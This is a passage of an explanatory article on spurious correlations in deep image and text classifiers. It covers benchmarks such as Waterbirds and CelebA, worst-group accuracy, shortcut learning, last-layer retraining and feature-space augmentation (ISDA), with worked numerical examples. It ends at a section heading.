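# Spurious correlations with other classes in deep classifiers, and counterfactual feature augmentation as a remedy

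## What is a spurious correlation, and how is its harm measured?

A spurious correlation is a regularity that holds for most training examples but fails on the rest, because it has no bearing on what the pictured object is. *Implicit Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Robust Learning* (Zhou, Wu and Ng, 2023) introduces the problem with an image classifier that can mistake a dog standing in water for a drake, a male duck, if most of the dogs in its training photographs stood on grass. If those photographs showed ducks in water but almost never dogs, a classifier that used water as a cue would have been right nearly every time.

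Spurious correlations also affect tasks other than classifying animals. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image textures, infrequent words in text and clinical heuristics in medical data among the cues that deep networks have wrongly exploited. Counterfactual feature augmentation, one family of remedies, changes the numbers that the network computes from each picture. During training, it shifts the numbers for a picture of a dog towards those typical of drakes and keeps the label "dog".

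### From a photograph to a label

A deep classifier first passes the input through many layers of computation, which turn the pixels of a photograph into a list of numbers, the feature vector $h$. The last layer then scores every class. For class $c$ it has a class weight vector $w_c$, as long as $h$, and a single number $b_c$. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry, summing the products and adding $b_c$ gives the raw score of the class, its logit:

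$$u_c = w_c^\top h + b_c$$

Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$q_c = \frac{e^{u_c}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Suppose the classifier gives the wet dog logits of 2 for "dog", 3 for "drake" and 0 for "polar bear". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 26%, 70.5% and 3.5%, so the classifier predicts "drake".

Training usually measures how bad that answer is with the cross-entropy loss, $-\log q_y$, where $y$ is the true class. Here the loss is $-\log 0.26$, or about 1.35. If the logit for "dog" had been 5, the probability of "dog" would have been 88% and the loss only 0.13. Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts all the network's weights to minimise the average loss over the training set. This average does not depend on the reason behind an answer, so a correct "dog" lowers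 it by the same amount whether the high logit came from the ears or from the grass.

### Core attributes, spurious attributes and groups

Most photographs of sea turtles have a blue background because sea turtles live in the sea, whereas tortoises live in many different places. Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, expect ordinary training on such photographs to produce a classifier that uses the background, while a marine biologist would use the feet or the shell. The feet and shell are core attributes, which make the animal a member of its class. The blue background is a spurious attribute, which is correlated with a class in the training data but doesn't make anything a member of it. For a given example, a spuriously correlated class is a wrong class whose typical spurious attributes the example shares. For a dog in water, that class is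 "drake", while for a white dog in snow it might be "polar bear", so members of the same class can be at risk of different mistakes.

To measure the damage, researchers sort the examples into groups. A group holds all examples with the same class and the same spurious attribute. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a benchmark for this purpose, Waterbirds, in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They cut birds out of the photographs in an existing collection and pasted them onto new backgrounds: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. In the training set about 95% of the birds of each class have the background that suits them. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups:

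| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Average accuracy is the share of all examples that the classifier gets right, and worst-group accuracy is the share it gets right in the group where it does worst. The two can differ widely. With the counts above, a classifier that ignores the bird and labels an image "waterbird" whenever it detects water, and "landbird" otherwise, is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of 4,795 images, an average accuracy of 95.0%. Its worst-group accuracy is zero, because it gets every landbird on water and every waterbird on land wrong. The 56 waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the images, so getting all of them wrong lowers average accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

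Real classifiers can score well on average while doing badly on one group. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way until it fitted the training set perfectly. It scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. When they stopped after a single pass through the data, average accuracy was only 3.5 points lower, at 93.8%, about what the background alone would give, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

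Those averages depend on a choice of weights. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set, so that there would be enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. They then averaged the group accuracies, weighting each group by its share of the training set. Without that weighting, the classifier that ignores birds would score 50% on the test set, which is no better than guessing.

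Measuring worst-group accuracy requires someone to name the spurious attribute and label the test examples for it, so the measure can miss a failure tied to another attribute. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models on 12 datasets and found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision, where precision is the share of examples assigned to a class that belong to it. Researchers also use worst-group accuracy on a validation set to choose training settings. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced in the same way as the test set, but Sagawa and colleagues warn that a typical application would have a skewed one, which would probably make this choice harder and noisier.

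### Rare classes and rare attributes

Waterbirds contains two imbalances at once. Waterbirds are rarer than landbirds, 1,113 against 3,682, which is class imbalance. And within each class one background is rare, which is attribute imbalance. Yang and colleagues separate the two with Bayes' theorem. Write $x_{core}$ for the core attributes of an input and $a$ for its other attributes. Then the probability of class $y$ is a product of three factors:

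$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{core} \mid y)}{P(x_{core})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{core})}{P(a \mid x_{core})} \cdot P(y)$$

The first factor represents the evidence from the core attributes, which should determine the prediction. Attribute imbalance distorts the second factor, and class imbalance distorts the third.

We can estimate the distortion from the Waterbirds counts if we assume for simplicity that the background depends only on the class, and ignore the evidence from the bird itself. If the classes were equally common and each appeared on its usual background 95% of the time, either background would favour its usual class by 19 to 1. With the actual class sizes, a water background favours "waterbird" by only 1,057 to 184, or about 6 to 1, while a land background favours "landbird" by 3,498 to 56, or about 62 to 1. The odds that the bird's shape has to overcome are therefore roughly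 ten times higher for a waterbird on land than for a landbird on water. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (November 2026), which still uses the benchmark, waterbirds on land are indeed the worst group, at 56.5%.

An attribute that is rare within a class does not by itself suggest another class. If a training set had few dogs in snow and few drakes in snow, a dog in snow would be unfamiliar, but the snow would not favour "drake". The snow would become misleading only if a third class, such as polar bears, usually appeared in it. Yang and colleagues therefore treat attribute imbalance and spurious correlation as separate conditions, though a dataset can have both. Zhou and colleagues link the two more closely, writing that imbalances in attributes generally lead to spurious correlations.

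### The four benchmarks

Much of the evidence on robustness to spurious correlations comes from specific versions of Waterbirds and three other datasets. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) set out these versions, and Zhou and colleagues later adopted them. The last two columns give the test accuracies that Yao and colleagues report for ordinary training.

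| Benchmark | Classes | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird, landbird | background | 4,795 | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| CelebA | blond, dark hair | gender | 162,770 | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Colored MNIST | digits 0–4, digits 5–9 | colour | 30,000 | 27.8% | 0.0% |
| CivilComments | toxic, non-toxic | identity mentioned | 269,038 | 92.2% | 56.0% |

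Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 63.7% here, 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment and 56.5% in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, all with ordinary training or something near it. A gap of a few points between methods from different papers therefore means little. Some Waterbirds labels are also wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes results on a corrected version.

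CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The training set has 71,629 dark-haired women, 66,874 dark-haired men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. Yao and colleagues, and later Zhou and colleagues, call dark-haired women a minority group, although it is the largest of the four by their own counts. Unlike in Waterbirds, the imbalance is lopsided. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so "dark" is the better guess for either gender, and always guessing it would be right for 85% of the images. Relying on gender therefore mainly harms predictions for blond men, who are less than 1% of the data.

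Colored MNIST is artificial by design. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, made the first version from MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. They put the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other, flipped 25% of the labels at random, and then coloured each image red or green so that colour usually matched the flipped label. In the version of Yao and colleagues the colours in the training set split 8:2 in one class and 2:8 in the other. The 10,000 validation images have an even split, and in the 20,000 test images the correlation reverses, to 1:9. (Their wording of the test ratio, read literally, leaves the correlation pointing the same way as in training. An average of 27.8%, far worse than tossing a coin, makes sense only if it reverses.)

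A classifier that used only colour would thus score 80% in training and 10% at test. One that used only shape would score at most 75% on either, because a quarter of the labels are wrong. With 20,000 test images, random variation in the label flips shifts that maximum by about 0.3 points either way, so a test score more than a point above 75% is hard to explain by shape alone. The flipped labels also distinguish Colored MNIST from Waterbirds. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) treats as canonical the case where core attributes predict the training labels perfectly and spurious ones do not. Waterbirds roughly fits that description, and a classifier can ignore its backgrounds with little loss of training accuracy. In Colored MNIST, ignoring colour lowers training accuracy by five points.

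CivilComments is the only text dataset of the four. It contains about 450,000 comments on online articles, and at least ten crowdworkers judged whether each was toxic. The version in use comes from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020). Other workers marked whether each comment mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Combining the eight identities with the two labels gives 16 groups. A comment can mention several identities or none, so the groups overlap and don't cover every comment. Koh and colleagues split each identity by label because a classifier could be equally accurate on two identities while wrongly flagging non-toxic comments about one and missing toxic comments about the other.

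It is unclear how much of the gap in CivilComments comes from spurious correlation. Toxic comments are a minority, and when Koh and colleagues sampled toxic and non-toxic comments equally often, without using the identities mentioned in them, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.0% to 69.2%. That part of the gap seems to come from class imbalance. Yang and colleagues classify CivilComments as having class imbalance and attribute imbalance but not spurious correlation, which they do find in Waterbirds and CelebA. Koh and colleagues add that some groups may just be harder to classify, for instance because people disagree more about which comments mentioning a given identity are toxic.

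### Counterfactual examples

The same doubt applies to any comparison between groups. The waterbirds pictured on land are different birds from those pictured on water, so a classifier might do badly on them for reasons unrelated to the background. A cleaner test is to take a picture of one bird and change only the background. The altered picture is a counterfactual example, which shows the same object with one attribute changed. If the classifier's answer changes from "waterbird" to "landbird", the background caused the change.

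Counterfactual examples can also serve as training data. A dog shown against the water typical of drake photos is still a dog, so the new picture keeps the old label, and with enough such pictures in the training set, water is no longer a useful cue. How hard these examples are to make depends on the attribute. The cut-and-paste procedure used to create Waterbirds could put any of its birds on either background, and recolouring a digit is trivial. In text, a program can swap one pronoun for another. But no simple edit can make the blond woman in a photograph look like a man without changing her hair, her expression or the lighting.

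## How does a classifier come to mistake one class for another?

When water is common in the training images of drakes and rare in those of dogs, training gives the water feature a positive weight in the "drake" class weight vector. The feature vector of a dog photographed in water is then at a smaller angle to the drake weight vector than that of a dog photographed on grass. If the drake logit rises above the dog logit, the classifier labels the dog a drake.

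### A dog in the water

Suppose the feature vector has only two entries. The first describes body shape and is positive for a dog-like body and negative for a duck-like one. The second describes the scene and is positive for water and negative for grass. Suppose also that the class weight vectors are (1, −1) for "dog" and (−1, 1) for "drake", and that $b_c$ is zero for both.

| Photograph | Feature vector | Dog logit | Drake logit | Probability of "drake" | Cosine with drake weights |
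|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | (2, −1) | 3 | −3 | 0.2% | −0.949 |
| Dog in water | (1, 1.5) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.196 |
| Duck-shaped dog on grass | (−1, −0.5) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.316 |

The classifier gets the dog on grass right because both entries count towards "dog". For the dog in water, the scene entry is 1.5, and the body-shape entry is only 1 because the water hides its legs. The drake logit is therefore 1 higher than the dog logit, and softmax gives "drake" a probability of 73%. The hidden legs alone would not have caused the mistake, because a dog half hidden by tall grass, at (1, −1), gets logits of 2 for "dog" and −2 for "drake".

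The last column describes the same change as an angle. If $\theta_c$ is the angle between the feature vector and the weights of class $c$, the logit is

$$u_c = \lVert w_c \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta_c + b_c$$

The angle to the drake weight vector is 162 degrees for the dog on grass and 79 degrees for the dog in water. When all classes have weight vectors of the same length and the same $b_c$, the classifier predicts the class with the smallest angle. Zhou and colleagues use the cosine of the angle to measure how strongly an example is spuriously correlated with a wrong class, and to set the augmentation strength.

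However, the angle alone isn't enough to tell what made it small. The third dog in the table stands on grass and has an unusually duck-like build. It has the same logits as the dog in water and a higher cosine with the drake weights, yet no spurious attribute is involved.

Real feature vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, and few of them correspond to a single concept such as "scene". But treating separate pieces of evidence as adding up is realistic, at least on Waterbirds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, gave a trained network three versions of each test image: the whole picture, the bird alone and the background alone. The sum of the logits for the bird and the background was close to the logits for the whole picture.

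### Why training gives weight to the scene

In the example, body shape would have been enough to tell dogs from drakes, so it isn't obvious why training should use the scene at all. Part of the answer lies in how training changes the weights. For each photograph with feature vector $h$, gradient descent changes the drake weights by

$$\Delta w_{drake} = \eta \, (t - q_{drake}) \, h$$

where $t$ is 1 for a drake and 0 for a dog, $q_{drake}$ is the current probability of "drake", and $\eta$ is a small number, the learning rate. Drakes add their features to the drake weights and dogs subtract theirs.

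Suppose a classifier is trained on photographs of 100 dogs and 100 drakes, each described by two features. Body shape is +1 for every dog and −1 for every drake. The scene is +1 for water and −1 for land, with 95 of the drakes on water and 95 of the dogs on land. If all weights start at zero, each class starts with a probability of one half. One gradient step over all 200 photographs, with learning rate $\eta$, then moves the drake weight on body shape to −100$\eta$ and the drake weight on water to +90$\eta$. The scene gets 90% as much weight as body shape, even though only body shape is always right. With these weights, the classifier mistakes a dog in water for a drake if the dog's body is obscured enough to bring its body-shape value below 0.9.

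Further training slowly reduces the scene's share. As the classifier fits the 190 ordinary photographs better, $t - q_{drake}$ shrinks for them, and the 10 exceptions have relatively more influence. The scene weight levels off when the effects of the two groups balance, while the weight on body shape keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of training time. Because training ends after a finite time, the classifier still relies partly on the scene. Researchers call this effect of unequal frequencies a statistical skew.

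Geometric skew can also make a classifier rely on a spurious feature, even after unlimited training. When a classifier can fit every training example, gradient descent gradually approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which separates the examples by a fixed margin using the smallest possible weights. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) compares the size of the weights needed to fit all the examples without the spurious feature with the size needed to fit only the minority examples, those with the unusual pairing. If fitting the minority takes far smaller weights, the maximum-margin classifier must give the spurious feature a large weight, but if the two sizes are about equal, that weight must be small.

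In Waterbirds, a classifier that uses the background and fits the 240 birds on the unusual background as exceptions can have smaller weights than one that fits all 4,795 birds by shape. It is less certain how far this explains real classifiers, because training stops well before the limit. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, trained last layers on features from Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments for ten times the usual number of steps, and the layers still had not reached the maximum-margin solution.

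A large network can also memorise the exceptions one by one. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that enlarging networks that could already fit the whole training set lowered average test error but could raise error on minority groups. They traced this to a bias towards solutions that memorise fewer examples. A network that uses the background has to memorise only the minority, whereas one that uses a noisy core feature may have to memorise more.

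One remedy was to discard majority examples until the shortcut no longer greatly reduced how much the network had to memorise. This worked in large networks where giving minority examples more weight had failed. In a comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, a network trained on equal numbers from each group scored 89.1% on the worst group of Waterbirds. The smallest of the four groups has 56 images, so this network trained on at most 224 of the 4,795 images.

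Small classes have a similar problem, because irrelevant attributes can fit them by chance. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (Hackstein and Bender, 2025) considers an attribute that is present in half of all images regardless of class. The probability that all $n$ examples of a rare class have the attribute, or all lack it, is $2^{1-n}$. For ten examples that is 1 in 512, so among 2,048 such attributes, about four would be expected to fit the class this way. Examples of the other class can show that the match is a coincidence, since only about half of them will have the attribute.

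Adding images of the common class can help only up to a point. Hackstein and Bender trained classifiers on tissue images with 100 examples in the rare class. One hospital supplied 90% of the images in that class and 10% of those in the common class. As they added more images of the common class, accuracy averaged over the groups rose at first, but it fell again at 30 common images for each rare one.

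### Simple cues come first

So far the two cues have been equally easy to compute, but in photographs they seldom are. A patch of blue, for example, is easier to detect than the outline of a duck. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, Shah and colleagues found in 2020 that networks can rely entirely on a simple feature and ignore a complex one that predicts the label just as well. Theorists have since tried to work out when this tendency, called simplicity bias, leads networks to favor the simpler feature.

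Using the shortcut can improve test performance as long as the test data resemble the training data. If most ducks are in water, for example, a classifier that doesn't use water as a cue loses useful evidence. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) measures how far a model's output still follows the original label when the input keeps its spurious part but gets a new core part, and proves a trade-off between this measure and test loss.

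*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as writing the shortest message that conveys the training labels. The message has two parts, a description of the rule and a list of corrections where the rule fails. Suppose a rule about water takes 100 bits less to describe than a rule about body shape, but is wrong for 5% of photographs, while the body-shape rule is never wrong. The corrections take about 0.29 bits per photograph, so the body-shape rule gives the shorter message once there are more than about 350 photographs. If the water rule is wrong for only 1% of photographs, that threshold rises to about 1,240.

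More data should therefore move a learner from the simple cue to the complex one, but the switch should take more data when exceptions are rarer. On a partly synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that neural networks adopted features in the same order as the best two-part messages did.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study how a network learns during training. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all +1 or −1. The class depends on whether the first two numbers differ, so neither number alone predicts the class. The third number is the shortcut, which matches the class in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, and the remaining numbers are noise. They train a two-layer network on fresh examples at every step.

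At first both features grow by a constant factor per step, but the shortcut starts out larger by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$. Soon the network fits nearly all the majority examples by the shortcut alone. Those examples then produce almost no gradient, so they contribute little to learning the core feature, even though it could have been learned from them too. If $\lambda$ shrinks fast enough as $d$ grows, the network ends up almost always right on the majority and almost always wrong on the minority, even with about as many examples as it would need to learn the core feature if there were no shortcut.

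When exceptions are more common, the outcome changes. In simulations with $d = 100$ and a large enough $\lambda$, the shortcut grew, then shrank, and some neurons picked up the core feature after about 500 steps. The network kept the shortcut as well, in a separate set of neurons. For a simplified single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the rate at which the core feature grows once the shortcut has settled:

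$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

The rate is 0.28 when 5% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so the core feature takes about three times as long to catch up in the second case. The proof covers only a small network trained on artificial data, in the limit where the share of exceptions approaches zero. Experiments are needed to determine whether a network trained on photographs learns both features.

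### Is the fault in the features or in the last layer?

A classifier may call the wet dog a drake because its feature vector contains no usable description of body shape, in which case no choice of last-layer weights would help. Or the feature vector may contain that description, but the last layer gives too much weight to the scene.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training networks on their own versions of Waterbirds and then removing the backgrounds from the test images. A network trained with the standard 95% correlation scored 73.8% on its worst group with backgrounds and 93.7% with the birds on plain grey. When every training bird had its usual background, the scores were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained only on birds on grey scored 95.5%. So even with no counterexamples in training, the network learned features that described the birds nearly as well as those learned without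 backgrounds.

If so, it should be enough to replace the last layer. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, has two stages:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the unbalanced training set.
2. Freeze the features, discard the last layer, and fit a new one by logistic regression on a small set with equal numbers from each group.

The second stage used about 500 images for Waterbirds, fewer than the 2,048 entries in the feature vector. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore added a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero, and averaged the weights learned from ten random balanced subsets. The table gives test accuracy before and after. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and the spurious attribute is the presence of words such as "no" and "never".

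| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, new last layer | Average, ordinary training | Average, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, most of the failure disappeared without any change to the features. Average accuracy fell because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the spurious attribute helps predict the class.

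However, the Waterbirds result owes a lot to earlier training. The network had first learned to classify ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, including many birds. When the network started from random weights, ordinary training scored 6.9% on the worst group, and a new last layer raised that only to 53.9%. ImageNet features that had never been trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7% with a new last layer. So the experiment shows only that training on Waterbirds preserved a good description of birds that the network already had. CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images, is better evidence that ordinary training can learn core features by itself, because a network that started from random weights reached 85.0% there with a new last layer.

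Accuracy also falls as the spurious correlation gets stronger. In a five-class version of Colored MNIST, a small network trained from scratch had a worst-group accuracy of 40.8% when 95% of the digits had their class's usual colour, and training a new last layer raised it to 91.6%. When every digit had its usual colour, worst-group accuracy was 0%, and a new last layer raised it to only 77.3%. A network trained without any correlation reached 94.5%. In a harder test, the simple cue was a handwritten digit and the core feature was a photograph of a car or truck. The core feature was hard to recover when the correlation was perfect.

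Features can also mix the two kinds of attribute. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions, but none of the malignant ones, had a coloured patch stuck beside them. A new last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch, the worst group, from 64.4% to 85.8%. Activation maps showed that some neurons responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch. Others responded to the lesion in images without a patch but to the patch in images that had one, and the new last layer still used some of these.

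The maps may be inaccurate, as Le and colleagues acknowledge, and the accuracies cast doubt on the idea that patches were the main problem. When they pasted patches onto malignant lesions, the original classifier got 65.0% right, almost the same as without patches. The training set had 14,445 benign images and 1,914 malignant ones, so class imbalance may explain much of the original classifier's low accuracy on malignant lesions. With the new layer, accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%, as one would expect if the layer simply made the classifier more likely to predict "malignant".

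Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard core attributes before the last layer. When they trained a new classifier on features selected from all the layers, worst-group accuracy improved significantly on several benchmarks.

Hill and colleagues found that retraining the last layer helped only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original training set, and did harm when they were worse balanced. They varied the balance of the two sets separately, with minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of majority groups. Some earlier experiments had found gains even when the retraining data were as unbalanced as the original training set, which would suggest that retraining has some benefit of its own. Hill and colleagues attribute those gains to hidden rebalancing, such as giving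 more weight to examples that the first classifier got wrong.

That finding fits the account of the dog and the drake. With the features fixed, the last-layer weights depend on how often each combination appears in the data used to fit them, so refitting them on unbalanced data produces much the same biased weights. The fault lies mainly in the last layer when the features come from broad earlier training or when the training set has enough counterexamples. When neither is true, more of the fault lies in the features.

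### Graffiti and water jets in ImageNet

The benchmarks so far were mostly built or chosen to contain one known spurious attribute. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched ImageNet for unknown ones. For each class, they multiplied each entry of the feature vector by the matching entry of the class weight vector to get that entry's contribution to the logit. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these contributions varied most across the class's training images. A direction often picked out a subset of the images. For hummingbirds, one direction corresponded to a bird feeder, which was visible in 15% of the training images.

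A person then looked at ten directions per class. For each direction, they saw the five training images with the highest values and an artificial image, made by altering a plain grey picture to raise the value as far as possible. They marked the direction as spurious if the artificial image mainly showed something other than the class object and the training images consistently contained that thing too. This took about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

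To confirm that these features could cause errors by themselves, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that contained the feature without the object. Four classifiers labelled pictures of graffiti "freight car", bird feeders "hummingbird" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". Some of these pictures contained another ImageNet class, such as bees on a feeder, and the classifiers still labelled them "hummingbird".

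Water jets are closer to the case of the dog and the drake, because both fireboats and fountains have them. Jets appear more often in the training images of fireboats, so the classifiers labelled many fountains "fireboat".

Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features. Each photograph contains a feature that classifiers associate with a class, but not the class itself. A classifier's score is the probability that it gives a higher class probability to a real image of the class than to an image with only the spurious feature. A perfect classifier would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5.

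| Classifier | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Spurious ImageNet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, trained to resist small hostile changes to images | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | larger ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| EVA-G | large mixed collection, then ImageNet | 89.8% | 0.919 |

Broader training helped, partly because the larger ImageNet has separate classes for some of the spurious objects, such as bird feeders. But even EVA-G, the most accurate classifier tested, ranked the image without the object above the real one in about 8% of comparisons. These classifiers date from 2023 or earlier, so it is an open question whether the vision models of 2026 make the same mistakes. The scores also overstate how often such errors happen in ordinary use, because the test set includes only photographs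 that at least two of four chosen classifiers had already got wrong. The ResNet50 in the first row was one of the four, which puts it at a disadvantage against the others.

Neuhaus and colleagues also removed the positive contributions of the spurious directions from the logits, without retraining. The ResNet50's score rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while its ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.6 points. This is direct evidence that those contributions caused many of the errors. Stronger classifiers improved much less, with EVA-G gaining 0.006.

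### Measuring whether two classifiers share features

A person had to recognise the bird feeder before anyone could call it spurious. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, use a second classifier for part of that job. Their method asks whether a change that lowers one classifier's output also changes another's:

1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, turns a photograph into a short code.
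2. The code moves in the direction that lowers the first classifier's output, usually until the output has dropped by 0.6.
3. The autoencoder turns the new code back into an image, which is the counterfactual.
4. The second classifier scores the reconstructed image before and after the change.

The relative change is the change in the second output divided by the change in the first. A value near 1 means the two classifiers respond to the same features, 0 means they don't, and −1 means they respond in opposite ways. As a check, Cohen and colleagues added 0.3 times the output of an arched-eyebrows classifier to the output of a smiling classifier. On an example image, the relative change between the two classifiers went from 0.01 to 0.97.

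In a comparison of classifiers for 40 facial attributes, all the classifiers used the same feature vector and differed only in their last-layer weights. Being male and having a big nose were strongly correlated in the training labels, but the relative change between the two classifiers was low. For having a pointy nose and smiling, the relative change was high although the labels were only weakly correlated. So a classifier won't necessarily use a correlation in the data, and two classifiers can share features even when their labels are only weakly correlated.

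On Waterbirds, the relative change between an ordinary bird classifier and a classifier for water backgrounds was 0.35. A network trained with Group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group (Sagawa et al., 2019), had a relative change of 0.25 and was much better at telling the birds apart. A third network, trained a second time with more weight on its earlier mistakes, had a relative change of 0.42 and did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

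These values depend on the autoencoder and the water classifier as well as on the bird classifiers. The autoencoder had difficulty altering birds, so it may have missed some of the features that the bird classifiers use. The water classifier was trained on the same Waterbirds images, where water usually appears with a waterbird. If it relied partly on the birds, it would respond to changes in the bird, and the relative change would be high even for a bird classifier that ignored the background.

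## How can training data be varied inside the feature space?

Cohen and colleagues' autoencoder had difficulty altering pictures of birds, and image generators in general take a lot of computation to train and run. But a classifier's last layer receives a feature vector rather than the picture, so to train that layer it is enough to change the vector as a new pose, colour or background would.

### Directions that correspond to attributes

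Upchurch, Gardner and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes*, found that plain addition can often make such a change. To put glasses on a man's face, their method works as follows:

1. A network trained on ImageNet computes features for photographs of men with glasses and of similar men without them.
2. Subtracting the average features of the second set from those of the first gives an attribute vector.
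3. The method adds a multiple of this vector to the features of a new face.
4. Gradient descent searches for an image whose features match the sum.

They compared the results with those of a generative network that edits faces. For 38 faces and six changes, such as adding a smile or a moustache, 136 online workers chose the image that best showed the change while keeping the person recognisable. The workers preferred the images made by addition by 12 to 1.

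An attribute vector includes everything that differs on average between the two sets. If the men with glasses were also older, adding the vector would age the face, so Upchurch and colleagues used only the 100 photographs in each set most similar to the face they were editing. They also used aligned faces and features from three intermediate layers, so their results are only indirect evidence that addition works as well for other subjects, or in the feature vector just before the last layer.

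### Shifts drawn from the class's own variation

*Implicit Semantic Data Augmentation for Deep Networks* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a training method, ISDA, based on this observation. Collecting two sets of photographs for every attribute of every class would take too much labelling. Random directions need no labels, but many would be meaningless, like putting glasses on a car. ISDA instead uses the variation already present in each class. Some people in the training photographs wear glasses and none have propellers, so the feature vectors of the class "person" should vary along the glasses direction but hardly at all along the propeller direction.

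A covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ summarises this variation for class $c$. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries measure how strongly two features rise and fall together. Along any direction $v$ of length 1, the variance of the class is $v^\top \Sigma_c v$. For an example with feature vector $h$ and true class $y$, ISDA draws a random shift from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $\lambda\Sigma_y$. The augmented feature vector $\tilde h$ keeps the label $y$ and has the distribution

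$$\tilde h \sim \mathcal{N}(h, \lambda \Sigma_y)$$

where $\lambda$ is the augmentation strength.

The features change as the network learns, so ISDA updates its statistics with every mini-batch, the small set of examples used for one training step. Suppose the estimates for class $c$ so far come from $n_c$ examples, and the new batch contains $m_c$ examples of the class with mean $\mu'_c$ and covariance $\Sigma'_c$. The updates are

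$$\mu_c^{new} = \frac{n_c\mu_c + m_c\mu'_c}{n_c+m_c}$$

$$\Sigma_c^{new} = \frac{n_c\Sigma_c + m_c\Sigma'_c}{n_c+m_c} + \frac{n_c m_c(\mu_c-\mu'_c)(\mu_c-\mu'_c)^\top}{(n_c+m_c)^2}$$

$$n_c^{new} = n_c + m_c$$

The last term in the covariance update accounts for the distance between the old mean and the batch mean. For a single feature, if 90 earlier examples have mean 2 and variance 1, and 10 new ones have mean 3 and variance 1, the combined mean is 2.1 and the combined variance is 1.09.

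These formulas give a feature vector from the first batch as much weight as one from the latest, even though the network has changed in between. Early estimates contain little information about meaningful directions because the network has hardly learned anything yet. ISDA therefore starts with almost no augmentation and increases it in proportion to training time by setting $\lambda = (t/T)\lambda_0$ at step $t$ of $T$.

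### Deriving the surrogate loss

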